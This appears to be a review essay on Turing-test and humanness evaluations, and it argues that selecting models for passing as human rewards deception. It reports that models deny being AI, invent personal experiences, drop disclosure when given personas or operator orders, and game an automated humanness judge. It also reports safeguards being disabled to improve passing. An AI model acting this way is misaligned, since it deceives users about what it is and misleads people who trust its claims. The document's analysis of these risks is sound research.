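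Other researchers have tried different languages and formats. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in a game where the judge put each question to a person and a model and gave a verdict after every answer. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups, and everyone was both judge and respondent, much as in Walsh's meta-Turing test. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people. With so few people, the experiment is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

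### What the judges rewarded

Turing's sample questions include a sum and a chess problem, but Jones and Bergen found questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games. Judges made small talk, such as about the witness's day or job, in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. (One game could fall into several categories.) The reasons judges gave follow the same pattern. The most common were linguistic style (27 per cent) and conversational flow (23 per cent), and many judges cited only a gut feeling. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) lists typos, gaps in knowledge and direct, informal replies among the things that made judges think a witness was human.

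Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences did worst, perhaps because the models were trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind.

Undergraduates identified the machines more often than Prolific participants did. They asked more logic and maths questions, but that was probably not the main reason, because they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates had more in common with the human witnesses, who were fellow students, and could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or the places to eat on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student in 69 per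 cent of games.

Judges who based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One chose a witness as the human for not knowing something that "any AI should know", and another because the witness had made an error. A gap in knowledge was still a fairly good sign of a real person in these games, which suggests that the models were not yet very good at faking one. A developer who kept selecting for wins would favour versions that hid more of what they knew, until the clue stopped working. This selection can be counterproductive for anyone who uses the game to measure intelligence, because a machine loses votes when it shows its ability.

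ELIZA won some of its games because judges found it sarcastic or rude and thought an AI wouldn't behave like that. In the 2023 games, some had thought it was too bad to be a current AI. Judges could only reason this way after getting used to polite and capable assistants, which are very different from ELIZA and its 1960s script.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. This would explain how a machine can seem more human than people do. If GPT-4.5 had been strictly indistinguishable from a person, judges would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73 per cent of the time, so they were noticing a real difference but taking it as a sign that the machine was the person. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the machine in nearly three games out of four.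 A developer who wants a machine to behave like a person should therefore aim for 50 per cent. Maximizing the score pushes the machine past that point, towards a character that fits the judges' idea of a person better than most people do.

There is some evidence of this in the 2023 games too. Judges often mentioned slang or abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a person, but rarely when they correctly identified a person. Jones and Bergen point out that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. Human witnesses might have matched the model if they had played the same slangy introvert.

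### Machines built to win

Gonçalves would reply that Turing ruled out machines engineered to pass, since otherwise the judge would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment. But other passages in the 1950 paper, besides the remark about deliberate mistakes, count against this reading. Turing's famous prediction is about programming computers "to make them play the imitation game so well" that judges often go wrong. He estimated that about sixty people could write the program by hand in fifty years, and then looked for a faster method. Even the sentence Gonçalves relies on, about natural fallibility, concerns a machine that is learning "its part in the imitation game". So Turing does not seem to have objected to building a machine for the game. The cheating he condemned in his 1951 lecture concerned only how a builder arranges a machine's experiences.

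If the exclusion holds anyway, it rules out ELIZA and the hand-written chatbots that competed for the Loebner Prize. Language models are a harder case because they learned to converse from vast amounts of text. Gonçalves accepts that they have made it possible for machines to pass. But the persona prompt looks like the special coaching that he says Turing wanted to avoid, and with the plain prompt both models lost most of their games.

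Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions and that a language model without any would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way with no special prompt. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also shows how hard Gonçalves's rule would be to enforce. The judge sees only the conversation, which looks the same whether the coaching was in the prompt or in the training, so the organisers couldn't rely on verdicts alone and would have to inspect how each entrant was made.

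Gonçalves also maintains that the imitation game was a thought experiment, and that Hayes and Ford were wrong to look for a practical procedure in Turing's paper. He may well be right about what Turing intended, in which case Turing did not recommend a bad test. But people do run the game and publish the scores, and the tricks still work on their judges.

### Tricks in a direct comparison

In response to the charge that the models won by "cheap tricks", Jones and Bergen argue that a model can lose for superficial reasons but cannot win on tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument has some merit. ELIZA has little besides tricks, and it lost about three games in four. A judge who is talking to a real person at the same time will usually notice when the other witness can't follow the conversation.

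The comparison covers only what the judge looks at, though. Most judges made small talk, which current models can do about as well as an ordinary person. When two witnesses do equally well on everything the judge has checked, a bit of slang or a missing apostrophe may decide the verdict. A trick that wouldn't help a weak program can therefore make a strong one win. GPT-4.5's win rate against people from the same two groups rose from 36 to 73 per cent when only its persona changed.

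It is debatable how much of the persona counts as a trick. Staying in character for a whole conversation takes skill, and GPT-4.5 apparently had more of it than LLaMa. But it is an actor's skill, and a high score for it is little evidence of whether the machine can do the sum.

The human participants were also unprepared. They mostly just chatted, while the machine used a persona that had been matched in a pilot to what judges believe. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether higher stakes or practice with feedback would make participants more discerning. Until someone does, the result shows only that a selected persona can beat unprepared people.

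### Lying inside the game and outside it

In 19 per cent of games the judge asked outright whether a witness was human. A machine that answered truthfully would normally lose on the spot, because the judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. It follows from the rules alone that a machine that wins when judges ask this question has to misstate what it is. A model also has no job and has not had a day, so if it answers small talk about them as a person would, it has to make something up. It could dodge such questions, as Goostman did, but judges noticed evasion, and verdicts that cited it were among the more accurate.

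This is deception in the sense defined earlier, since the persona was chosen for the experiment because it produced the false belief. The judges had agreed to play and knew that one witness would be pretending, so nobody was wronged.

None of this shows that the models have a lasting tendency to deceive. Jones and Bergen selected among prompts and finished models but did not train any models. The experiment therefore left GPT-4.5 unchanged, and it stops playing the character when the prompt is removed. They also had no reason to measure how the models behave when nobody has asked them to pass for human.

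Training a model on the verdicts would reinforce the behaviour that led to each win, and in many wins that would include denying being a machine. The model might do this only in conversations that resemble the game, or it might also do it when a customer on a helpline asks whether they are talking to a real person. To find out, the developer would have to ask the model in ordinary settings, before and after the training, what it is.

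## Changing an imitation game so that a false identity earns nothing

Machines in an imitation game deny being machines because the rules reward it, and organisers can change the rules. Researchers have proposed such changes since the 1990s. Some proposals remove one trick but still reward a machine for passing as human. Others remove that reward, usually by giving up the free conversation in which Turing's judges could ask about anything.

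### Make the players judge too

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge. Walsh quotes Watt's condition for passing, which is that the machine should tell a person from a machine whenever a human judge could, and fail whenever a human judge would. Watt wanted to study "naive psychology", the everyday understanding of other minds, and he meant the test more as a thought experiment than as a goal for AI research.

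A machine that only judges doesn't have to impersonate anyone, so it gains nothing from a character that excuses its mistakes. But Robert French objected the same year that cheating would be easy. A simple program with no understanding of minds could ask everyone a fixed list of questions that people answer easily and machines get wrong, then mark the replies against a key.

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports a version of the inverted test. The researchers collected 616 games in which undergraduates questioned either a person or a machine, then gave the transcripts to 50 other students and to the language model GPT-4o. The original interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, the student readers 60 per cent and GPT-4o 49 per cent. These overall figures are less informative than separate rates for people and machines, because 395 of the games had a machine in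 them and a judge who always answered "AI" would also have been right 64 per cent of the time.

| Judge | People correctly identified | Machines correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 71% | 60% |
| Students who read the transcripts | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% |

GPT-4o answered "human" for 81 per cent of the transcripts. The average of its two rates is 58.5 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the student interrogators, so it had some ability to tell people from machines, but less than they did. It judged the most successful persona, an informal character who made spelling mistakes, to be human 95 per cent of the time.

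GPT-4o also did not meet Watt's condition, since its verdicts matched the interrogators' much less closely than the readers' verdicts did. But the readers disagreed with each other fairly often, so Rathi and colleagues doubt that matching any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard.

Walsh's meta-Turing test combines the inverted test with the original. People and machines talk to one another, and everyone judges everyone else. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it reliably picks out the machines that people also recognise as machines. A chatbot that only dodges questions would fail as a judge. French's question-asking program would probably fail too, because the people it questioned would notice the routine.

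Half of this score still rewards a false identity. A machine that identifies every other player correctly but admits to being a program when asked will fail, because it has to meet both conditions to pass. If the organisers averaged the two halves instead, that machine could get at most 50 per cent, while an equally good judge that lied convincingly could get 100. The need to seem human also affects the judging half, since fewer players will vote that a machine is human if it asks efficient but robotic questions.

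Walsh also exempts a machine from having to spot any rival that people consistently take for human. Without this exemption, a program that had passed could later fail because somebody entered a better competitor. But the exemption makes the judging half easier as machines improve. If all its rivals pass as human, a machine has none to spot, and in one-to-one conversations it could meet the judging condition by answering "human" every time, which is close to what GPT-4o did. Walsh suggests that organisers might retire the test once a machine has passed it.

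### Rules against particular tricks

Walsh proposed several smaller rules that would also work in an ordinary imitation game. One admits only college-educated adults and machines that imitate them. This rule excludes Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old, but not the introverted, slang-using persona that beat real people in Jones and Bergen's games, because many students fit that description.

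Another rule stops players from changing the subject. An outside judge could supply a new topic at regular intervals, or each player could choose the topic for half of the conversation, and a player who didn't stay on topic would risk failing. This would hurt a chatbot that depends on whimsy, but it would do little against a language model that can talk about any topic while claiming to be a person.

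Walsh considered five minutes too short and suggested 30 minutes, or letting the players continue until they are certain. Extra time gives a judge more chances to catch a contradiction, but only if the judge knows how to use it. In the 2025 study, the students who chose the questions were only slightly more accurate than those who read the transcripts, and the difference could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen's judges could not reliably identify GPT-5 even after 15 minutes.

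The size and make-up of the pool matter when players judge each other. With one person and one machine, the person knows the other player is the machine without asking anything. Walsh recommends at least a dozen of each. He would also admit only the best available programs, because a developer could otherwise enter several bad ones to make another look good. Programs by the same developer would not judge each other, in case they collude. These precautions make the result harder to rig, but they don't change what earns a vote.

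The pass mark can make matters worse. For games with a person and a machine side by side, Walsh proposed 50 per cent, the rate expected if judges cannot tell them apart. For one-to-one conversations, he proposed that no judge should identify the machine or, if that proved too strict, that at least 90 per cent should mistake it for a person. But the students in the 2025 study recognised real people only 71 per cent of the time. To meet the 90 per cent rule, a machine would have to seem considerably more human than people do, which rewards the exaggerated characters that already win.

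### Ask questions that have right answers

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which replaces the conversation with multiple-choice questions. In a typical question, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to choose whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so the program seems to need the common-sense knowledge that a small object fits inside a bigger container.

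The first contest, held in New York in 2016, offered $25,000 for a program that scored 90 per cent. The best program scored 58 per cent, according to Walsh, while guessing would have scored about 45. People had averaged 92 per cent on a set of 160 example questions.

Most of the tricks from the imitation game are useless here. A machine earns nothing by pausing, misspelling words or claiming to be a child, and deliberate mistakes lower its score. The test's makers still have to worry about other ways a machine could get the right answer without the ability they want to measure.

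Language models closed the gap by 2019. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues took RoBERTa, a model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on about 40,000 new questions of the same type, called WinoGrande. It then got about 90 per cent of the original questions right. The researchers had written the new set partly because they suspected that models were exploiting word associations. For example, a model could answer a question about lions eating zebras because "they are predators" just by associating the word "predators" with lions. The researchers filtered out many questions with such clues.

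So a machine could no longer win by misleading a judge, but it might still win by using a shortcut, and the test's makers needed new questions to find out whether it had. The test is also narrow. A system that knows what fits inside a suitcase may not be able to hold a conversation or give good advice, both of which Turing's judges could have tested.

### Have experts mark the answers

In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that encode expert knowledge, proposed keeping the conversation but making it about expert work. A machine and an elite scientist answer questions in the scientist's field, such as astrophysics, and the judge is another leading scientist in that field. The judge can pose problems and ask for explanations or theories, as with any colleague, so a machine gains little from small talk.

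But Feigenbaum kept the identities hidden and had the judge guess which player was the colleague, so a machine could still benefit from slowing down or making a mistake, as in Turing's arithmetic example.

The remedy is to have the judge mark the answers instead of guessing who wrote them. The organisers can then tell the judge which player is the machine, and a quick, correct answer counts in the machine's favour. However, people tend to rate text lower when they think a machine wrote it. Organisers can avoid most of this bias by leaving names off the answers and giving no points for identity, although experts may still recognise a machine's style.

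Dropping the identity question can change which system wins. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared image-captioning programs. GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. A developer who selected for passing as human would have kept BLIP. The standard measures are also limited, since they mostly reward overlap with captions that people wrote, but across the programs in the study, scores on them had little relation to how well a program imitated people.

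Expert marking is expensive, and experts make mistakes. The rule gives no marks for a false identity, but a confident wrong answer may still get a good mark if the judge can't solve the problem.

### Recruit better judges

Organisers who want to keep the identity question could look for judges who are harder to fool. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five people who frequently used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. They noticed words that AI models overuse, and also paid attention to formality and originality. People who rarely used AI for writing did little better than guessing.

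It isn't clear that this skill carries over to chat, where a message may be only a few words long. Rathi and colleagues found no link between students' self-reported knowledge of language models and how accurately they judged transcripts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 33 AI experts caught machine-made answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising people. Practice with feedback improved ordinary judges only slightly, and that improvement could be due to chance.

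That study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026, is much larger than the others. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, three in language and three in vision. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones. In most of these tests the judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it.

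In conversations, the human judges recognised 66 per cent of the people but only 47 per cent of the machines. A simple statistical classifier, reading one sentence at a time, recognised 65 per cent of the people and 67 per cent of the machines. Its lead was larger for image captions, where it recognised 83 per cent of the machine ones and the human judges recognised 46 per cent.

This comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from many labelled answers by the same systems and the human judges had no training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on only as many examples as people had received in the feedback experiment, it did worse than people on captions and about as well on conversation. Classifiers also did slightly worse than people on conversations by systems that were not in the training data. An organiser who used a classifier as the judge would need new labelled examples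 whenever developers entered a new model.

The chatbots that fooled people also differed from those that fooled the classifier. BlenderBot was the hardest for people to detect in conversation and the easiest for the classifier. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* introduced its original version, and human comparisons guided some of the design. Choosing designs this way may have removed the signs that people notice and left others that a classifier can use, although the study wasn't set up to test this.

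A general-purpose chatbot is a much worse judge than a trained classifier. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each asked hidden participants up to ten questions. They correctly identified a machine only three times, out of 98 attempts according to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026). On average, they gave the machines an 88 per cent chance of being human and the real people 78 per cent. Newer models may do better, but replacing human judges with one of these chatbots would have increased the reward for a false identity.

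### When judges improve, so can the disguise

In a live version of the game, Zhang and colleagues let a judge question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time. The judges were right every time. The model's safety training may have helped them, because it sometimes answered personal or dangerous questions by saying that it was an AI program. The researchers then ran 188 more games with LLaMA-3-70B after disabling its safeguards. The judges made mistakes in these games, though fewer in longer conversations. The two models differ in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the whole change. But a developer who kept whichever version won more games would have a reason to stop the model from admitting that it is an AI.

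Better judges don't remove the reason to build a disguise, because a machine still wins only when its disguise works. If the judges catch every candidate, all the scores are the same and the developer can't use them to choose among the candidates. If a few get through, they will tend to be the ones with the best disguises, apart from any that were lucky, and developers who build on them will start the next round with more skilful impostors.

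An automated judge is especially vulnerable to this because a developer with access can run it as often as they like. Suppose a detector catches nine out of ten drafts of a message. If its errors are independent, a developer who writes 16 drafts has an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of getting at least one past it. Drafts by the same model tend to share the same faults, so the real chance would be lower at first, but training the model on the drafts that got through would raise it.

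The frequent AI users in Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's study were good at detecting AI-written articles, even those that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. This is encouraging, but rewriting a text once is a weaker attack than many rounds of selection against the same readers. Better judges clearly help an organiser who only wants to measure how good a disguise is, but when a developer trains on their verdicts, they mainly raise the skill a model needs to lie successfully.

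### Score the judge

A game can also reward the person for catching the liar. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which a person questions two machines. The player knows that both are machines, so neither gains anything by seeming human. Each is a copy of GPT-4.1 playing a part in a fictional case, such as a hacked email account. One is instructed to answer truthfully, while the other may lie but doesn't have to. After asking each at most four questions, the player chooses one to "shut off" and wins if it is the liar.

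Visitors to an Italian-language science festival finished 415 games and found the liar in 56.6 per cent of them. That is probably slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about five points. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Players who accused a machine outright were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the rest. The difference could be luck, or these players may have made up their minds too early and given the liar a chance to deny everything convincingly.

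Most players asked both machines similar questions, many of them about the facts of the case, but the style of the answers gave more useful clues. On average, the liar asked the player a question back three times as often as the truthful machine, and it hedged in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 17 per cent. A simple statistical model using such markers identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of games. Even choosing the machine that had written fewer words worked 60.8 per cent of the time. However, the statistical model was trained on games in which the liar was already identified, an advantage the players didn't have, and these clues may not work for other language models.

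Organisers could use a game like this to test what helps people catch lies, for example by telling half the players to watch for evasive questions. Candussio and colleagues also suggest using it to compare models trained to be honest.

However, the same results can also be used to score lying, because the liar survives every game that the player loses. A developer who kept the best survivors would again be selecting for deception, and the habit of answering with a question would probably soon disappear. The prompts already tell both machines that their survival depends on convincing the player to shut off the other one, which gives even the truthful machine a reason to be persuasive instead of merely clear. An organiser could delete that instruction without changing how the player wins.

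The table sets out the main rule changes and what an organiser would pay for each.

| Rule | What it stops rewarding | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts only as judge | Playing a character | A fixed list of questions may be enough to pass, and people disagree about the right verdicts |
| Every player also judges | Passing as human without being able to spot machines | Many more conversations, and a machine still has to pass as human |
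| Educated adults only, with set topics | Child personas and changes of subject | Less freedom for the judge, and adult personas still work |
| Longer games | Disguises that last only a few minutes | More of everyone's time, with little benefit if judges don't know what to ask |
| Questions with right answers | Impressing or misleading a judge | Narrow coverage, and a need for new questions as models learn shortcuts |
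| Experts mark answers, with no points for identity | Delays, deliberate mistakes and denials of being a machine | Experts' time, possible bias against AI, and errors that experts miss |
| More skilful human or automated judges | Disguises that fool only ordinary judges | Recruitment or new training data, and a continuing reward for better disguises |
| The judge earns the score for finding a liar | Seeming human | A machine with permission to lie, whose survival record nobody may use for selection |

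## Rating how human a system seems

Researchers can ask a judge to rate how human a speaker sounds, rather than to guess which speaker is the machine. The judge may know from the start that the speaker is a chatbot, so the chatbot doesn't have to deny being one. It can still get a better rating by mentioning a childhood, a headache or a favourite restaurant.

### Scales, pairs and Google's two questions

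The simplest method is a scale. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate short texts on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Scales are easy to run, but raters use them differently, and the first system a rater sees affects how they score the next.

Li and colleagues designed the paired comparisons of ACUTE-Eval partly to avoid these problems. They tested three wordings of the humanness question on one pair of conversations, with about 20 raters for each. "Which speaker sounds more human?" produced 76.9 per cent agreement, while asking which speaker was the human and which the bot produced 71.4 per cent, a difference of about one rater. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* later reused the question with the highest agreement.

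The researchers also screened the raters, which probably affects the results more. Each rater first compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who didn't prefer the real person. This removes careless raters, but also attentive ones with an unusual idea of what sounds human.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's chatbot Meena and a score called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, which replaces the question of how human a system seems with two narrower ones. A judge decides whether each reply makes sense and, if it does, whether it is specific to the conversation. The score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

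A chatbot that gives only safe, generic replies scores badly on the second question. To show why this matters, the researchers made a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a real conversational model. But none of the bot's replies was specific, so its average across the two questions was 35 per cent, below DialoGPT's 51. The full version of Meena averaged 79 per cent and people averaged 86.

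Both methods come from a time when chatbots often repeated themselves or lost track of the conversation, which current models rarely do in a short chat. They are still useful examples because Adiwardana and colleagues removed deception about identity from the test. Before the live conversations, the researchers told judges that they would be talking to an experimental chatbot, so that developers would have no reason to try to fool them.

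### Invented experiences

Telling judges that a system is a chatbot doesn't stop it from inventing a life. In an example from the Meena paper, one speaker says they love tennis. The reply "That's nice" isn't specific enough, but an enthusiastic reply about Roger Federer is, even though a chatbot has never watched a tennis match. The instructions tell judges to reject replies that are factually wrong, yet the paper presents this one as a good answer.

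One of their test conversations makes honesty even harder. The chatbot's side already contains a line about liking science fiction films, and the other speaker asks for its favourite. Naming *Back to the Future* counts as sensible. A chatbot that said it had never seen a film would contradict the earlier line and might fail. Similarly, many of Li and colleagues' conversations came from a task in which each speaker, human or machine, receives a few made-up traits, such as being left-handed, and chats in character.

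Chatbots can also pick up such claims from their training data. For *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) collected about 900 two-turn dialogues from nine sources and asked people whether a machine could truthfully say what was in them. In some sources that developers commonly used for training, raters judged 20 to 30 per cent of the utterances impossible for a machine. One example was a remark that a film had made the speaker cry. The ratings were similar whether people imagined a digital assistant or a futuristic humanoid robot.

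A model that merely copies such a remark isn't deceptive in the sense used here. If developers keep the versions of the model that people rate as most human, the remark may remain because it suggests a person with a past. The judge may not be deceived, and may just enjoy the banter about tennis. The harm comes later, if a user takes a chatbot's story about recovering from surgery as first-hand evidence. Telling users that they are talking to a machine only partly protects them, since the ELIZA effect occurs even with very simple programs.

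### What untrained raters notice

Clark and colleagues asked 780 people to rate five passages each, taken from stories, local news and recipes. Raters who saw human texts mixed with GPT-2's identified the source 57.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing, for raters who saw texts from the newer GPT-3 instead.

The reasons raters gave are more useful to a test designer than their accuracy figures, which current models have made obsolete. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 group, 47 per cent of the points concerned form, such as spelling or tone, 25 per cent concerned content, and the rest concerned what machines can do. Raters cited the same features for opposite verdicts. For example, some took grammar mistakes as a sign of a person, and others took them as a sign of a machine. GPT-3 wrote a story in which a pirate wished to be at home with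 his wife and son, and one rater thought no machine would understand that wish.

A developer who selected on these ratings would mostly select for style. GPT-3's remaining faults were more often in content, such as wrong facts and contradictions, which raters noticed less. If Q is accuracy, its weight w in S = wQ + (1 − w)C must have been small.

Training evaluators with three example texts and explanations raised their accuracy slightly, to 55 per cent, and doubled the share of comments about content. The gain in accuracy was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should move towards asking whether a text is useful.

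Raters still pay attention to style. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) asked people how they had decided which of two chatbots seemed more human. Of the 55 who answered, 22 mentioned brevity, 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality, and 11 mentioned imperfections such as filler words.

### Whether people prefer human-like language

Developers sometimes assume that users want a chatbot to sound like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested this with an automatic measure of tone. For a text s, it is

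HumT(s) = log [P("he said" or "she said", followed by s) / P("it said", followed by s)]

The probabilities come from GPT-2. "Hello!" scores above zero because a person is more likely than a thing to say it, and a string of computer code scores below zero.

The researchers applied the measure to five datasets that pair a preferred reply with a less preferred one. People chose the preferred replies in four of the datasets, and an AI model chose them in the fifth. In all five, the preferred replies were less human-like on average. The differences were small, and the largest was about 4 per cent. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3 per cent more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

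These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tone. The two replies often came from different models, and a weaker model may have been both chattier and less helpful. In one pair, the losing reply included a claim to be 30 years old, and the winning reply included a statement that it came from an AI. Raters may have disliked the false answer, the tone or both.

Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a Llama 3 model on 500 pairs from these datasets in which the preferred reply was the less human-like one. Annotators then compared the new version, DumT, with the original on 500 prompts where their tone clearly differed. They preferred DumT for 40 per cent of the prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who chose the original called it friendly and engaging. Those who chose DumT found it more concise, and some objected to a machine saying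 it was sorry. So a developer can apparently remove much of the human tone without making users much less satisfied, at least on general questions, though people who want emotional support may feel differently.

A model that people prefer can behave less like people. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), researchers first trained a model to match answers people had written, then trained it on which of those answers people preferred. The second step made the model fit the preferences better but write less like people. For example, if seven in ten people answer a question warmly and three answer curtly, a model that always answers warmly no longer resembles the group.

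A researcher who wants to simulate people should therefore fit a model directly to human answers. A developer who wants a helpful assistant has little reason to measure how human it seems, but preference votes aren't a safe replacement because they can reward flattery.

### Training a model to sound human

A few developers have optimized for human-likeness directly. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-5 explain what distinguished the people from the machines in transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party games. They reduced its explanations to 32 cues, including hesitation and imperfect recall, sharing personal experiences, and avoiding talk about being an AI. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how well each cue predicted which witness was human, and kept the 16 cues with the largest weights.

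Brief, casual replies had the highest weight (1.37), followed by typos and uneven punctuation (0.71). Some personal cues had negative weights, including concrete details about oneself (−0.19) and cultural references from personal memory (−0.50). Perhaps the machines, many of them playing a character, used these cues more often than real people did. But the cues overlap, so a single weight is hard to interpret.

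These weights were based on who was actually human rather than who the judges thought was human, which gives the score some protection against tricks that only make a system seem human. A developer who trained on judges' impressions would lack that protection and might well reward the personal details.

Hasan and colleagues used the score to train seven models to play medical patients. They tested one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, with 69 people who each played a doctor, chatted with two patients at a time and said which seemed more human. The trained version won 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 for the original and 34.3 for GPT-4o-mini. The published counts imply that the two Qwen versions were compared directly only 108 times, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Scores on emotional-intelligence tests changed little in most of the seven models. A simulated patient is supposed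 to invent its symptoms, so the experiment can't show whether such training makes an ordinary assistant make more things up.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot trained partly on a reward for sounding human. When the researchers used an existing language model as the judge, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies that the judge rated as human. They then trained their own judge on labelled human and machine messages. Scoring messages without the preceding conversation rewarded replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context, so they included the conversation. This made the judge harder to exploit, but its score still measured human style rather than truth.

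Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, come closest to testing the effect on honesty. They rewarded five small models for answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and trained comparison models with the reward reversed. One model trained to be human-like said it felt anxious about its existence ending and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". Yet when asked whether they were human, these models clearly said they were AI. A designer therefore has to test separately for false claims to be human and for invented experiences.

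All five human-like models also scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower than their reversed counterparts on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On another test, where a user suggested an answer that might be wrong, the human-like models were correct slightly more often. Accuracy did not collapse overall, but neither test measures false claims a model makes about itself.

The evidence on direct optimization is limited. It shows that training can make a system sound more human and that an automated judge is easy to exploit, but not how much such training increases invented experience. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), which also trained models towards casual conversation, left the ethical effects to future work.

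### Admitting to being a machine

The conflict with honesty is sharpest when a user asks whether they are talking to a person. The right answer, "I'm an AI", is also one of the least human-sounding. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often models give it. The researchers collected 3,152 questions in five languages by asking people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 per cent of the responses were direct questions. Others were questions about the speaker's life, or tasks such as joining a video call.

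In the main test, 17 text models and 6 speech models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent and were asked only the direct questions. Their instructions didn't mention disclosure. Depending on the model, the text models said they were AI 8 to 92 per cent of the time, and the speech models 10 to 57 per cent. GPT-4o did so 13 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 86 per cent, so a low rate isn't inevitable. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model.

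Operators can instruct models not to disclose that they are AI, and the models usually comply. When researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the best three models of each type, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90 per cent with no role to below 5 per cent.

A role can have a similar effect without any such order. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models where their expertise came from. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of replies. When the instructions gave them a human profession, they did so in 36.2 per cent. Some models described medical schools and surgical residencies they had never attended, which the instructions encouraged by giving the neurosurgeon 25 years of experience. Telling the neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about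 its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent.

The experiments didn't select any of these models for human-likeness, so the results don't show that ratings caused the denials. But given these results, developers can't assume that a model that is honest as an assistant will stay honest in a role that people rate highly.

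The law increasingly requires disclosure. California's BOT Act, in effect since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader, requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. A notice at the top of the chat may be enough to comply, but it does little good if the chatbot later tells the user that it is a person.

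### Rate the qualities separately

A designer can replace "How human does it seem?" with questions about what users need, such as whether a reply is clear and whether it answers the question. If warmth matters, as it might in a companion app, judges can rate that too. With separate scores, a developer can improve clarity without also rewarding the system for claiming to have had a childhood.

Human-like behaviour can still be worth measuring as a risk. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model to play the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations. Three judge models label specific behaviours in the replies, and the researchers report how often each occurs. They also check whether these counts match people's perceptions by comparing the responses of 1,101 people who had talked to either a highly or a minimally human-like system.

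False claims of human experience should count as errors. The clearest cases are claims about a body, a family, an education or a job. Claims about feelings are harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether an AI could have any, so a designer might record them separately. Stories the user asked for are not errors, and neither are symptoms described by a simulated patient in a medical class.

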